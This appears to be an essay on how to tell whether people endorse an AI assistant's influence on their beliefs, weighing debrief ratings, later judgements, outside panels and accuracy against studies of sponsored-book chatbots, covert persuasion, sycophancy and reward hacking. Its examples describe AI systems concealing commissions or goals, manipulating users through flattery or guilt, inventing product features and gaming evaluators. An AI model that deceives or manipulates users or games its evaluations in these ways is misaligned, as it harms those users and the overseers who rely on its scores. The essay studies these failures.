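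About 44% of those who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points out of 10 on the American policy proposals and 1.30 on the chatbot proposals, counting moves in either direction.

To compare these changes with deliberation, the researchers calculated each proposal's average change among people who discussed it with a model and among people who deliberated about it in the original poll. The two averages were significantly associated across proposals, both for American policy (p = 0.02) and for chatbots (p = 0.01). The travel group showed no significant association (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26), which suggests that discussing the topic mattered and that merely using a chatbot did not. However, the travel group was only a third as large, which makes an association harder to detect.

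These p-values measure how surprising the observed association would be if there were no real one, not how strong it is. Hewitt and colleagues show the strength in a chart but don't state a coefficient in the text. If all the proposals were independent, such p-values would correspond to correlations of roughly 0.4 or slightly more. Proposals on the same topic are related, so the actual figures may differ. A correlation of that size would leave more than four fifths of the variation between proposals unexplained. Noise in both sets of averages weakens the observed association, as Hewitt and colleagues point out, so the underlying one is probably stronger.

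The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the original polls but hardly changed after the AI conversations (a rise of 0.03). The overall spread of opinion fell in the polls and rose slightly after the conversations, although the rise did not differ significantly from the control group's (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that sycophancy may be the reason, since a chatbot that agrees with everyone would not bring opponents closer together.

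The six models moved participants' opinions in similar ways, but participants liked some models more than others. They rated GPT-5 lower than the others on most qualities, and found DeepSeek's model accurate, compelling and enjoyable. Participants' opinions of a conversation were therefore a poor indicator of how it had changed their beliefs.

### What the benchmark leaves out about individuals

The association holds between proposals, so it doesn't show whether any particular person changed her mind well. Suppose Priya's full-consideration attitude to a wealth tax is 0.8 and Tom's is 0.2. After talking to a chatbot, Priya is at 0.2 and Tom is at 0.8. Their average is still 0.5 and the spread is the same as it would be under full consideration, but each of them has an appropriateness of only 0.4.

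A correlation also does not detect a push that is the same for every proposal. If deliberation shifts opinion on three proposals by +1, 0 and −1, and a chatbot shifts it by +3, +2 and +1, the correlation is perfect, even though the chatbot has made people more favourable to a proposal that deliberation turned them against. Anyone using the benchmark to look for a hidden incentive would also need to check the size and direction of each shift.

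A shift in one person's answers is hard to interpret. Goyal and colleagues examined a control group from the 2023 Meta forum, whose members answered the same survey twice without deliberating. They compared the two sets of answers using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if ranking people from most opposed to most supportive gives the same order both times, and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.385. People's answers evidently change a good deal without any discussion, so a change of a point or two after a chat may not be due to influence.

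The more basic limitation is that nobody asked participants whether they endorsed the model's influence. They reported whether the chat had changed their views and rated the model's responses as accurate, compelling, enjoyable or too long.

Kroner Dale and colleagues treat a zero or negative correlation as a warning sign, but they don't regard a correlation of 1 as the ideal, partly because a different random sample might have shifted differently after deliberating. They also accept that a model could move people in the right direction with faulty or one-sided arguments. Hewitt and colleagues note that a developer shouldn't automatically penalise a model for departing from the polls, because the model might have given people better information than the polls did. They would be more suspicious of a departure that benefits the company behind the model. No random sample of the public has deliberated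 about the saver's fund, so in her case there is no poll to compare the model with.

### What accuracy can score

People who put truth first can argue that believing something means taking it to be true, so the saver can't consistently accept a belief as her own while thinking it false. If she endorses the belief that her fund has no exit charge, she does so on the assumption that there is no charge, but there is one. An accuracy check therefore tests a condition that her endorsement already depends on. It could also catch influence that nobody notices. A skilled enough persuader might leave no trace that the saver or a panel could recognise, but her belief about the exit charge would still be false.

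Some outside verdicts already depend partly on whether what the user believes is true. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI systems, uses a rubric to judge whether a user has come to believe distorted information. The answer is "no" if the information she accepted is accurate, even if she expresses strong conviction.

Factual beliefs are the easiest to score. In the earlier example, the saver's estimate of the chance of an exit charge fell from 50% to 10% during the conversation. Since the charge exists, the squared error of her estimate rose from (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25 to (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. Her beliefs should be scored as well as the assistant's statements, because the assistant could have caused this error without saying anything false, by calling the fund flexible and leaving out the charge.

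When researchers check a choice against the person's stated needs, the score depends on how they weight those needs. The fund scores 20 if the saver's five needs count equally, but 60 if she gives 60 points to a return above inflation and 10 to each of the others. Only she can supply the weights, and she has to do so before the conversation, as with the list of needs.

Other changes can't be checked against a correct answer. Whether the United States should tax wealth depends partly on facts, such as how much money the tax would raise. A researcher can check people's beliefs about those facts, but not how much they ought to care about equality or whether the saver is wrong to dislike risk. For this reason, accuracy can't replace DeliberationBench for most of its 65 proposals, and Kroner Dale and colleagues want developers to use the benchmark alongside tests of whether models affect people's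 belief in true information.

Open factual disputes fall somewhere in between. Nobody yet knows whether the fund will beat inflation over the next ten years. Researchers could wait to find out, but a single outcome wouldn't show whether the saver's confidence was reasonable, because a 70% forecast should fail three times in ten. They could instead use expert consensus as the answer key, but then they would be relying on outside judgement again, which raises the same questions about who the outsiders are.

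### Whose values, and who persuades the panel?

Outsiders may impose their own values. A panel of cautious people, for example, might call any pitch for an investment fund manipulative. *Be Happy* recounts Riley's similar argument that the spread of nudges could shift decisions from citizens to technocrats.

Researchers can reduce the problem by asking outsiders narrower questions, such as whether the assistant hid something relevant, which is less a matter of taste than whether the saver should own the fund. They can also recruit people with different values, report how far they disagree, and ask them to judge by the saver's list of needs instead of their own preferences. Deliberative polls go further, because people only need to agree on the process. But as Hewitt and colleagues admit, experts still have to choose what goes into the briefing materials, and the ideal of deliberation comes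 from Western liberal democracy. Under any procedure, the way other people changed their minds can't settle what the saver should think, because a full-consideration attitude, as Luskin and colleagues define it, depends on the person's own values.

Another worry is that the transcript may persuade the panel too. In the discussions that Goyal and colleagues studied, an average of 28% of a group's members said nothing about a given proposal. These silent members' opinions still followed those of the speakers, by 1.19 points for each point of support voiced, compared with 1.60 for all participants. The link was also stronger among silent members when speakers justified their positions well. These members were present for the discussion, whereas the panel would read it afterwards, and the study can't establish cause. Still, it gives little reason to think that people who only observe a discussion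 are immune to persuasion.

Researchers can guard against this by measuring the readers' own opinion of the fund before and after they read the transcript, and giving less weight to the verdicts of those whose opinion improved. They can also tell the readers about the exit charge, because readers can't tell from a transcript what the assistant left out. Flattery aimed at the saver probably works less well on them. DeliberationBench avoids the problem of judges being swayed, because the people who set its standard never saw the AI conversations.

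How reliably observers detect manipulation has to be tested, but even simpler judgements about transcripts are hard. When four graduate students labelled 40 of the statements in Goyal and colleagues' study as opposed, neutral or supportive, all four agreed on only 37.5% of them.

### True beliefs and bad means

An accuracy check counts a true belief as a success, however the person acquired it. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, gives an example that shows why someone might object. Anna wants to persuade Bob of her strongly pro-choice view on abortion. She knows some true facts about fetal development that Bob would take as evidence against it, but she deliberately leaves them out because she thinks they would mislead him. Breakey calls this rational manipulation. Anna sincerely believes her conclusion and gives Bob good reasons for it, but she withholds evidence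 he would consider relevant, and he has no compelling reason to expect this.

Breakey argues that Anna wrongs Bob even if she is right about abortion, because Bob did not consent to a discussion on those terms. She also doesn't respect him as someone who can weigh evidence for himself, and she interferes with his control over his own life. Expectations matter too. Jurors know that the rules keep certain evidence from them, and customers know that salespeople present one side. The saver's case depends on whether she took the assistant for a salesperson or an adviser, and nothing in the conversation indicated that it was selling.

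A defender of accuracy can reasonably reply that researchers should score more of Bob's beliefs. He may be right about abortion, but he probably also believes, falsely, that Anna has told him everything important she knows. The saver was similarly wrong to believe that the assistant had no stake in her decision. If researchers also score beliefs about the conversation itself, they will detect a lot of deception that they would otherwise miss.

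Defenders can also point out that influence can be respectable without consisting of arguments. In *Nudges in a post-truth world*, Neil Levy defends "nudges to reason", which make people more responsive to genuine evidence, for example by presenting it through a source the audience won't reject out of hand. Critics object that this works on non-rational parts of the mind, because the same evidence deserves the same weight whoever presents it. In *Nudges to reason* (2017), a reply to one of these critics, Levy maintains that such nudges may threaten autonomy only in certain uses and circumstances.

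*When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* distinguishes outcome rationality from process rationality, and the dispute depends on this distinction. A person shows outcome rationality if she ends up doing what a rational person would do, however she gets there. She shows process rationality if the way she decides would give accurate results fairly reliably and not just by accident. An accuracy check on one conversation measures something close to outcome rationality, but most scholars who have written about nudges and rationality have focused on process rationality.

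### A correct conclusion reached through guilt

Suppose the saver had instead talked to an assistant that earns no commission and steers her away from the fund. It describes the exit charge and the risk of loss accurately. It also tells her that a good mother wouldn't gamble with her family's home, and it repeats this whenever she asks about returns. She can see that it is making her feel guilty. Eventually she gives in and leaves the money in savings.

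She correctly concludes that the fund is wrong for a house deposit. The savings account meets four of her five needs, so the accuracy score is 80. She also has no false beliefs about the conversation, because the assistant hid nothing. Yet ten outsiders might well score the influence at 25, on the grounds that she decided out of guilt rather than because of the exit charge.

Someone who trusts accuracy could try to explain the low verdict in terms of accuracy. The same guilt would have kept the saver out of a suitable fund, so the method would score badly over many conversations. This is a strong reply if the assistant uses guilt indiscriminately, but it fails if the assistant uses guilt only when its advice is correct. That assistant would have an excellent accuracy score over any number of conversations, and the outsiders would still object. Endorsement includes accepting how a change came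 about, so the outsiders are right to ask about the method, which an accuracy score alone doesn't assess.

Although DeliberationBench belongs with the case for outside judgement, it wouldn't capture their objection. Hewitt and colleagues call it a procedural benchmark, and the polls do get their authority from a fair procedure. But the benchmark compares the resulting opinion shifts. If guilt produced the same shifts as deliberation, that would count in the assistant's favour.

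Outsiders also have difficulty judging this case, because some emotions fit the facts. A parent who might lose a house deposit has reason to be afraid. The Stanford Encyclopedia's list of manipulative tactics includes inducing an emotion that makes an option "seem more appropriate than it really is". Outsiders can't use that test to decide whether the assistant went too far until they know enough about the fund to judge how appropriate the option is.

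They also can't claim to have seen something the saver missed, since the pressure was obvious. Their only remaining advantage is their detachment. She might tell them that she had put off an honest look at the risks for months, until the guilt finally made her take one.

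## The view that no single measure should decide

The main argument for relying on several measures is that they fail in different cases. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would have approved of the assistant that used guilt, and one who looked only at the debrief rating would have approved of the assistant with the hidden commission.

Suppose each of the four measures passes bad influence one time in five, and their errors are independent. A researcher who uses one measure then accepts 20% of bad influence. If she requires a pass on at least three of the four, she accepts about 3%.

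Several measures are also harder to game than one. Flattery can raise the saver's debrief rating, but it can't remove the fund's exit charge. It would probably be easier for an assistant to recommend a suitable account than to find a trick that fools the saver that afternoon, the saver a year later and strangers, and also passes a check against the facts.

### Four rules applied to the saver

Anyone who uses several measures needs a rule for combining them. The saver's scores were 70 after the debriefing, 35 a year later, 60 from the outsiders and 20 for accuracy. Suppose that influence passes if it reaches 50:

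| Rule | Result for the saver | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of all four scores | 46.25 | Fails |
| Average of her own two judgements | 52.5 | Passes |
| Veto by any score below 30 | Accuracy is 20 | Fails |
| Accuracy first where the question is factual, her own judgement otherwise | Accuracy of 20 on whether the fund meets her needs | Fails |

The ordered rule in the last row uses accuracy to decide factual questions, such as whether the fund meets the needs she listed. It leaves the question of whether flattering her was acceptable to her own judgements, and at 52.5 the flattery passes. This is more informative than an average because it separates a bad recommendation from the tolerable way it was made. But someone has to sort the questions first, and a company selling a fund would have a reason to classify suitability as a matter of taste.

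The result of the plain average changes easily. If the researcher had asked for the delayed judgement at three months, when the saver would have given 75, the average would have been 56.25 and the influence would have passed. If the saver cares mostly about beating inflation, her accuracy score is 60 and the average is also 56.25. No score is then below 30, so the veto no longer applies either.

#### Weights are a moral choice

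A researcher could give the saver's own judgements more weight than the other two scores, but her judgements would need at least 80% of the total weight for the average to reach 50. Whether 80% is too much depends on how much say she should have over her own case, which can't be determined statistically. A researcher who uses equal weights is still making that choice, because equal weights give her exactly half the say.

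*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives the example of Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob objects to this influence beforehand but approves of it afterwards. The story can be retold so that the influence seems desirable, without changing the numbers assigned to his evaluations, so those numbers alone may not be enough to decide which evaluation should count.

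Adding up evaluations over time is also a problem, because repeated later evaluations can outweigh the others. Bob initially values the first dose of conspiracy content at −100, but once converted he values each later dose at +100. A system that maximises the total over three or more steps will therefore convert him. Similarly, if a researcher asked the saver for a new judgement every month and averaged them all with the outsiders' verdict and the accuracy score, the saver's judgements would soon outweigh the other two.

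#### What a veto costs

Giving every measure a veto avoids having to weight them, but it blocks good influence along with bad. Suppose each measure also wrongly rejects good influence one time in five. Requiring all four measures to approve, rather than any three, cuts the share of bad influence that gets through from about 3% to 0.2%, but it also cuts the share of good influence that gets through from 82% to 41%.

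For example, Charlie, another character in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought that he might later question. If his initial view were treated as a veto, a therapy chatbot could do little for him. The paper compares eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences an AI system should serve. Some permit undesirable influence, and others are so cautious that in many settings the system can only do nothing. A veto therefore makes most sense where a wrong approval does much more damage than a wrong refusal.

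### How economists handle conflicting choices

Economists have a similar problem when people's choices conflict with each other or with what they say they want. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes revealed preferences, which explain what a person does, from normative preferences, which represent her actual interests. It lists five conditions that tend to make the two differ: passive acceptance of a default, complexity, limited personal experience, third-party marketing, and costs and benefits that fall at different times. All but passive acceptance plausibly apply to the saver.

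They then describe six ways of estimating normative preferences and call none of them ideal. Some resemble the saver's four measures, and their evidence gives reasons for and against each:

- **Later choices.** New credit-card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones. They learn from paying, which is a reason to trust judgements that people make after living with a product.
- **Self-reports.** At one company, two thirds of the employees who answered a survey said they were saving too little. A third of those planned to save more within two months, but almost none did.
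- **Informed opinion.** Beshears and colleagues would give extra weight to experts without conflicts of interest and to people with real training. However, small doses of education often change nothing. If a five-minute debriefing leaves the saver's rating at 70, she may simply not have absorbed it.

They advise governments to recommend something only when the measures tend to agree, to leave people free to ignore the recommendation, and to withdraw when the measures contradict each other. An assistant following this policy would explain the fund and the savings account to the saver but recommend neither.

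This policy is attractive because nobody has to choose weights. But withdrawing isn't neutral, because some default stays in place whenever an adviser steps back, and defaults affect what people do. In Beshears and colleagues' own figures from four companies, 25% to 43% of new staff had joined the retirement plan after six months when they had to sign up, against 86% to 96% when the company enrolled them automatically. The saver's default was to leave her money where it was, which happened to suit her.

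Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a stricter test. One option is unambiguously better for a person than another only if she never chooses the second when the first is available. When her choices conflict, they leave the ambiguity unresolved. If the saver picked the fund in March but would pick the savings account a year later, neither is unambiguously better for her. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other criterion can draw finer distinctions without sometimes overruling a choice.

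Bernheim and Rangel would reduce the ambiguity by discarding choices that a person makes while misunderstanding her options. In their example, someone picks one option after hearing both described, but picks the other when part of the description is in writing. If the room was too dark to read in, we learn little from the second choice.

The saver did not know about the exit charge when she bought the fund or when she gave her debrief rating. If a researcher discards the purchase and the rating, only her later judgement remains. This seems the best way to resolve the conflict between 70 and 35 in her case. The facts help decide which of her judgements to trust, so accuracy no longer has to be scored separately and weighed against them. This method wouldn't help with the assistant that used guilt, because she misunderstood nothing there.

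Bernheim and Rangel see two problems with the simpler approach of going with whatever a person chooses most often. First, the count depends on how one divides up the situations, since one can always invent more variations of the same choice. Second, the person may understand her options best in a situation that is rare. A full debriefing could be such a situation.

### Asking people to reconcile their own answers

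Researchers can also show a person her conflicting judgements and ask which she wants to keep. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, tried this with 596 Cornell students, who made hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. Each student faced the same investments in several forms, for example as a gamble in two stages and as a single gamble with the same final odds. The researchers then took the students through their inconsistent answers:

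1. A student saw two of her conflicting choices on one screen and said whether the situations were different enough to justify different choices.
2. If she thought the choices should match, she said which one better represented her preference. She could still change her mind and keep both, or switch both.
3. She explained why she had revised her choices or left them alone.

The researchers also asked students about pairs of choices that already matched, as placebos, to see whether being asked was enough to make them change an answer. The 237 students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later revised 1.9% of the placebo pairs and 46.0% of the inconsistent pairs. Over the two sessions, inconsistencies fell from 22.4% of those possible to 8.4%.

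The students did not make all their choices consistent. Some chose differently depending on whether they had already turned down a safe investment, and the rate of this inconsistency barely changed, from 13.9% to 14.2%. For those students, the difference may have been a real preference.

A researcher could likewise show the saver her 70 and her 35 and ask why they differ. The saver might say the 70 was a mistake because she didn't know about the exit charge. Or she might stand by both scores because the assistant treated her tolerably but sold her the wrong fund. Averaging the scores to 52.5 would hide either explanation.

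The reconciled answer may not be the right one. When the students explained their revisions, 45.7% of the explanations were that the first choice had been a mistake, and 38.4% were that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues take this to mean that the students had come to understand their preferences better, but a sceptic could say that answering the questions was one more influence that needs endorsing. The wording may also have nudged students towards consistency, since the screen told them they had chosen one option "but" had chosen the other in another question. Benjamin and colleagues recommend using "and" instead in future.

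They compared the two sessions for signs that students were moving towards stable preferences. Students' initial choices agreed across sessions 68.1% of the time and their reconsidered choices 72.2% of the time, a modest improvement for a procedure that took about an hour per session.

Bernheim and Rangel have a more basic objection. A choice between two earlier choices is just another choice, made in its own circumstances. Someone who lets it override the others needs a reason, and a fourth choice could always override the third. Benjamin and colleagues' reason is that reconsidered choices should be closer to what people would choose after full deliberation and without errors, but they acknowledge that they haven't validated this assumption. The procedure also works only when the earlier choices conflict. If the assistant had persuaded the saver to give 80 both times, there would be nothing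 to reconcile.

### When the measures share a mistake

The estimate that requiring three approvals out of four would let through only 3% of bad influence assumed that the measures' mistakes were unrelated. In the saver's case they are related, because neither she, at the debriefing, nor the outsiders knew about the exit charge. Their scores of 70 and 60 share the same error, so they shouldn't count as two separate pieces of evidence in the assistant's favour, and averaging them to 65 doesn't remove the error.

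A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how much independent evidence remains. If *n* equally good measures have errors that correlate at *r* with one another:

effective number of measures = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Four measures whose errors correlate at 0.5 are therefore worth 4 / 2.5 = 1.6 independent ones.

Panels of language models show how large the loss can be. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the votes of nine models carried only about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. Going beyond five judges added almost nothing, and no way of weighting the votes could recover the missing information. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten models were worth 3.51 independent judges, even when all ten agreed. In one of its examples, 1,000 votes gave a *z* score of 2.03, above the usual significance threshold of 1.96, when the analysis treated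 every vote as independent. The score fell to 1.52, below the threshold, when the analysis treated all the votes on the same pair of answers as one observation.

These models weren't judging endorsement, but a company that uses them to read transcripts for manipulation would probably face the same problem. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains why adding more judges doesn't solve it. Averaging reduces errors that only one judge makes, but not those caused by a misleading feature that every judge rewards. If all ten models reward a warm, confident tone, all ten may approve of the assistant's flattery. The company would learn more by asking the saver one question about her exit charge than by adding an eleventh model.

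### Choosing a measure for its use

The right measure also depends on its use, and training an AI system on a measure changes how reliable it is as evidence. Suppose a developer compares ten versions of an assistant by their debrief ratings. The ratings contain small errors, but the top-rated version is still one that people endorse. The developer then trains the assistant on these ratings, and training explores a vast number of variations. One of them is unusually good at making people feel fine about manipulation. Its true endorsement is 40, but an error of 45 points raises its rating to 85, so it is rated above an honest version with a true endorsement of 75 and a rating of 77.

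This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the damage depends on whether extreme errors are more common than extreme quality. If extreme errors are rarer, optimising the measure continues to help. As they become more common, the correlation between the measure and the true goal among the top scorers falls towards zero and can turn negative, at which point further optimisation does harm. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar course during training. High scores reflect real quality at first, but strong optimisation then produces outputs unlike those the evaluator learned from, and the scores come to reflect superficial features instead.

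*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained on legal reasoning with a proxy reward for surface features of its answers. The proxy rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero, and the correlation between the two was also near zero. Anyone who saw only the proxy would have thought the training had worked well.

Measures of approval conflicted when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that automated tests had generally looked good and the users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and launched the update, then began withdrawing it within days.

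The measures were not independent here either. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and it believes this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Its user trials also used thumbs ratings as one measure, so their results could partly reflect how well the model had learned to earn a thumbs-up. That made the testers' unease the more independent evidence. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems even when user trials look good, which is in effect a veto.

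Developers should therefore keep at least one good measure out of training. Which one depends on what they need the others for.

A training signal has to be easy to collect for a huge number of answers and hard for the model to influence. Immediate approval is easy to collect, but Carroll and colleagues point out that a system could learn to earn it through manipulation. Accuracy is a better signal for factual questions. For other questions, ratings that people give after seeing simulated consequences seem preferable, for the reasons Liang and colleagues give. Judgements that people make after seeing the real consequences usually arrive too late to use in training.

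Before release, a developer can debrief a few hundred people who have talked to the new version. Their average ratings are good enough for comparing versions if the developer hasn't trained on them. Outside experts can read the transcripts as a second check. A veto is reasonable at this stage because delaying a launch usually does less harm than exposing millions of people to a manipulative assistant.

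After releasing an assistant, a company can't debrief users about a hidden incentive that nobody has found. It can still check the assistant's factual claims, have outsiders read a sample of conversations, and ask users months later whether they stand by what they did. It should look at the worst results as well as the average, because the average will barely move if 2% of savers lose their house deposits and everyone else is pleased.

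Research ethics calls for a different approach, because the question is whether a researcher has wronged a particular participant. If 95 people out of 100 accept the deception once they hear about it, their approval doesn't cancel the objections of the other five. Researchers should therefore consider each participant's debrief rating separately and let any participant withdraw their data. They should also check what each participant now believes, even when the rating is high, because a participant who forgives the deception may still believe that the fund has no exit charge.

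## Whether first, informed and later judgements agree

The saver's debrief rating of 70 and her delayed judgement of 35 are invented, and real people might be more consistent. In three recent experiments, people judged the same AI conversation twice, first straight away and then after receiving new information. In a fourth, people received the information before the conversation.

### Second thoughts after a reveal

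The two studies in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* involved 2,012 regular eBook readers, who each picked one book from a catalogue of 5,495 and expected to receive it. The software marked a fifth of the books they saw as sponsored, at random. Each participant used one of five versions of the shop:

- **Search:** a search page with sponsored books at the top of the results.
- **Neutral chatbot:** a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally.
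- **Persuasive chatbot:** a chatbot with instructions to talk people into the sponsored books.
- **Persuasive chatbot with warning:** the same, except that participants read a warning beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book.
- **Covert chatbot:** a persuasive chatbot with instructions to avoid arousing suspicion.

Participants then chose between keeping their book and taking $1. After that, the researchers explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again.

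| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any steering | Kept the book before debriefing | Kept it after debriefing | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33.1% | 31.8% | −1.2 |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30.3% | 27.0% | −3.2 |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 37.6% | 32.4% | −5.2 |
| Persuasive chatbot with warning | 55.5% | 39.9% | 38.8% | 33.8% | −5.0 |
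| Covert chatbot | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38.2% | 33.0% | −5.2 |

All the drops except the one for search were statistically significant, but they were small next to the original effect. The persuasive chatbot raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 34 points compared with the neutral one, and the debriefing lowered the keep rate by 5 points. The researchers conclude that participants largely stood by their choices.

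I think the keep rate is too blunt a measure to support much confidence in that, because almost two thirds of participants had already taken the dollar and had no book to give up. Of the 152 people who first kept a book after talking to the persuasive chatbot, 26 (17%) switched to cash, which is a good deal more than 5%.

Participants also couldn't swap their book for a different one. The tactic most strongly associated with successful persuasion was adding caveats and warnings about the other books. If the chatbot put a reader off the thriller she would have enjoyed most, she might wish after the debriefing that she had chosen the thriller, but still prefer the book she had to a dollar. Her decision to keep it would look like approval. Or she might be happy with her book, since the researchers built the catalogue from lists of popular books and assigned sponsorship at random.

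Comparisons between versions are difficult too, because the keep rates combine people who had chosen sponsored books with people who hadn't. Only 22% of those who used the search page had chosen a sponsored book, so few of them had a reason to reconsider after the debriefing. The difference between the neutral chatbot's 3.2-point drop and the persuasive chatbot's 5.2-point drop could also be due to chance (2.0 points, with a standard error of about 1.7).

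Smith and colleagues asked for ratings instead. Their chatbot's harmful aim depended on the topic a participant had picked. For example, it might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. Participants sent it seven to ten messages, and those in the warned group saw their first warning after its third reply. These are the average ratings of its advice, from 1 to 7, before and after the researchers revealed the aim:

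| Rating of the advice | Unwarned, before reveal | Unwarned, after reveal | Warned, before reveal | Warned, after reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.91 | 3.93 | 3.76 | 3.15 |
| Well-rounded | 4.54 | 3.66 | 3.20 | 2.73 |
| Biased | 4.30 | 5.28 | 5.55 | 5.85 |
| Helpful | 4.74 | 4.09 | 3.70 | 3.29 |
| Plan to act on it | 4.24 | 3.63 | 3.23 | 2.81 |

Both groups thought less of the advice after the reveal, and all ten changes were statistically significant. But even when the unwarned participants knew that the chatbot had a harmful aim, they rated its advice slightly above the midpoint of 4 for helpfulness, on average.

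Participants re-rated their belief before the reveal but not after it. At that re-rating, the unwarned group had moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's aim, compared with 3.3 points for the warned group. The lower ratings of the advice don't show how much of that movement either group reversed after the reveal.

### Whether the first answer predicts the second

A falling average doesn't tell us whether the people who approved most at first still approved most after the reveal. Smith and colleagues don't report that correlation, but one can work it out from their standard deviations. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations of the first and second ratings, and *s*_d is the standard deviation of the individual changes, then:

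*r* = (*s*₁² + *s*₂² − *s*_d²) / (2 × *s*₁ × *s*₂)

For the unwarned group's accuracy ratings, the standard deviations are 1.63 before the reveal, 1.76 after it and 1.31 for the change, so *r* = (2.66 + 3.10 − 1.72) / 5.74 ≈ 0.70. Across all five ratings, the correlation ranges from 0.64 to 0.81 in the unwarned group and from 0.66 to 0.88 in the warned group. It is lowest for bias and highest for plans to act on the advice. The reveal lowered people's opinions of the advice, but those who thought better of it than others did beforehand tended to do so afterwards too.

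The choices about books were even more stable. Of the 2,012 participants, 97 gave up their book after the debriefing and 17 decided to take one, so 94% made the same decision both times.

These figures probably make the immediate rating look better than it is, because participants answered the same questions on the same scale a few minutes apart and could remember their earlier answers. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, this comparison is closer to a test of reliability than of validity.

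By the end, both groups knew the chatbot's goal, but the unwarned group still rated the accuracy of the chatbot's advice higher (3.93) than the warned group did (3.15). If debrief ratings depended only on what people know about the influence, the groups' ratings should have been closer.

There are several possible reasons for the gap:

- The warned group had seen individual tactics pointed out, so they knew more about how the chatbot worked.
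- The chatbot had instructions to back off when someone resisted, so the two groups may have had different conversations.
- People may have tried to stay consistent with their first ratings.
- The unwarned group had moved further towards the chatbot's view, which could have made its advice look more accurate.

The last of these is the most troubling for anyone who relies on debrief ratings, because it is the old objection that influence can cause people to approve of it. The experiment wasn't designed to distinguish it from the others.

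When asked how much the reveal had changed their opinions, the warned and unwarned groups gave similar answers, but the unwarned group's ratings of accuracy, well-roundedness and bias had changed significantly more. In their written answers, warned participants more often said that the reveal confirmed a suspicion, while unwarned participants more often described it as news. This may explain the mismatch, because someone whose suspicion has just been confirmed may feel that her opinion has changed a lot when her rating has barely moved. It is therefore better to collect ratings before and after the reveal than to ask people how much they changed.

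### Finding out how the choice turned out

A debriefing tells people what the chatbot was designed to do, but they may care more about whether its advice was good. Liang and colleagues ran a shopping study with 200 participants, each with one requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The products' features were hidden, so participants had to ask a chatbot about them. One version of the chatbot was trained on ratings of conversations alone, and the other on ratings that took simulated outcomes into account.

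Participants decided whether to buy something and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated their satisfaction again, and buyers could return the product. The researchers counted returns as regret. They also calculated each participant's utility, which was −1 for an unsuitable purchase and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable purchase, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the maximum was 1.

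| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate satisfaction | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |

Immediate satisfaction was almost the same for both chatbots, and very slightly higher for the worse one. Once the outcome was known, satisfaction differed by more than a point. The better chatbot's average rating barely changed, so a researcher who had tested only that one might well have concluded that immediate ratings were a good substitute for later ones.

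In the book experiment, too, participants' ratings did not reflect the fact that one chatbot was pushing a sponsor's books. Participants rated their overall experience at 4.16 out of 5 with both the neutral chatbot and the persuasive one, compared with 3.85 for search. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* also found no significant difference between versions in how confident people were that their book was a good fit.

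Liang and colleagues also tracked satisfaction and utility, both on a scale from −1 to 1, while they trained chatbots, this time with a language model playing the customer. When they trained a small model, Llama-2-7b, on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while utility fell. With their main training method, satisfaction ended at 0.97 and utility at −0.71. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Training on hindsight ratings produced lower satisfaction, at 0.41, but utility rose to 0.18.

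These training results depend on a simulated customer, which is a reason for some caution. In a separate check, though, the simulated customer's choice between two shops matched the majority choice of 30 people in all ten scenarios.

Hindsight came very quickly in the human study, which the median participant finished in just under five minutes. Buyers learned only whether the product met their requirement, and they had no reason to doubt the researcher who told them. Someone who owns a television for a year learns much more about it, but she may never learn some of what matters to her.

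A later judgement can still miss a false claim, as one of Liang and colleagues' examples shows. A simulated customer wants a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot, trained with hindsight, says that only a $950 model has them, although a $770 model does too. The customer buys the expensive one. Its racks adjust, so she has no reason to lower her rating unless someone tells her about the cheaper model, and waiting longer to ask her wouldn't necessarily change that.

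### Telling people beforehand

Researchers can also reveal the influence before it starts. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one side of a policy issue on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no notice, and a second saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated. A third saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal.

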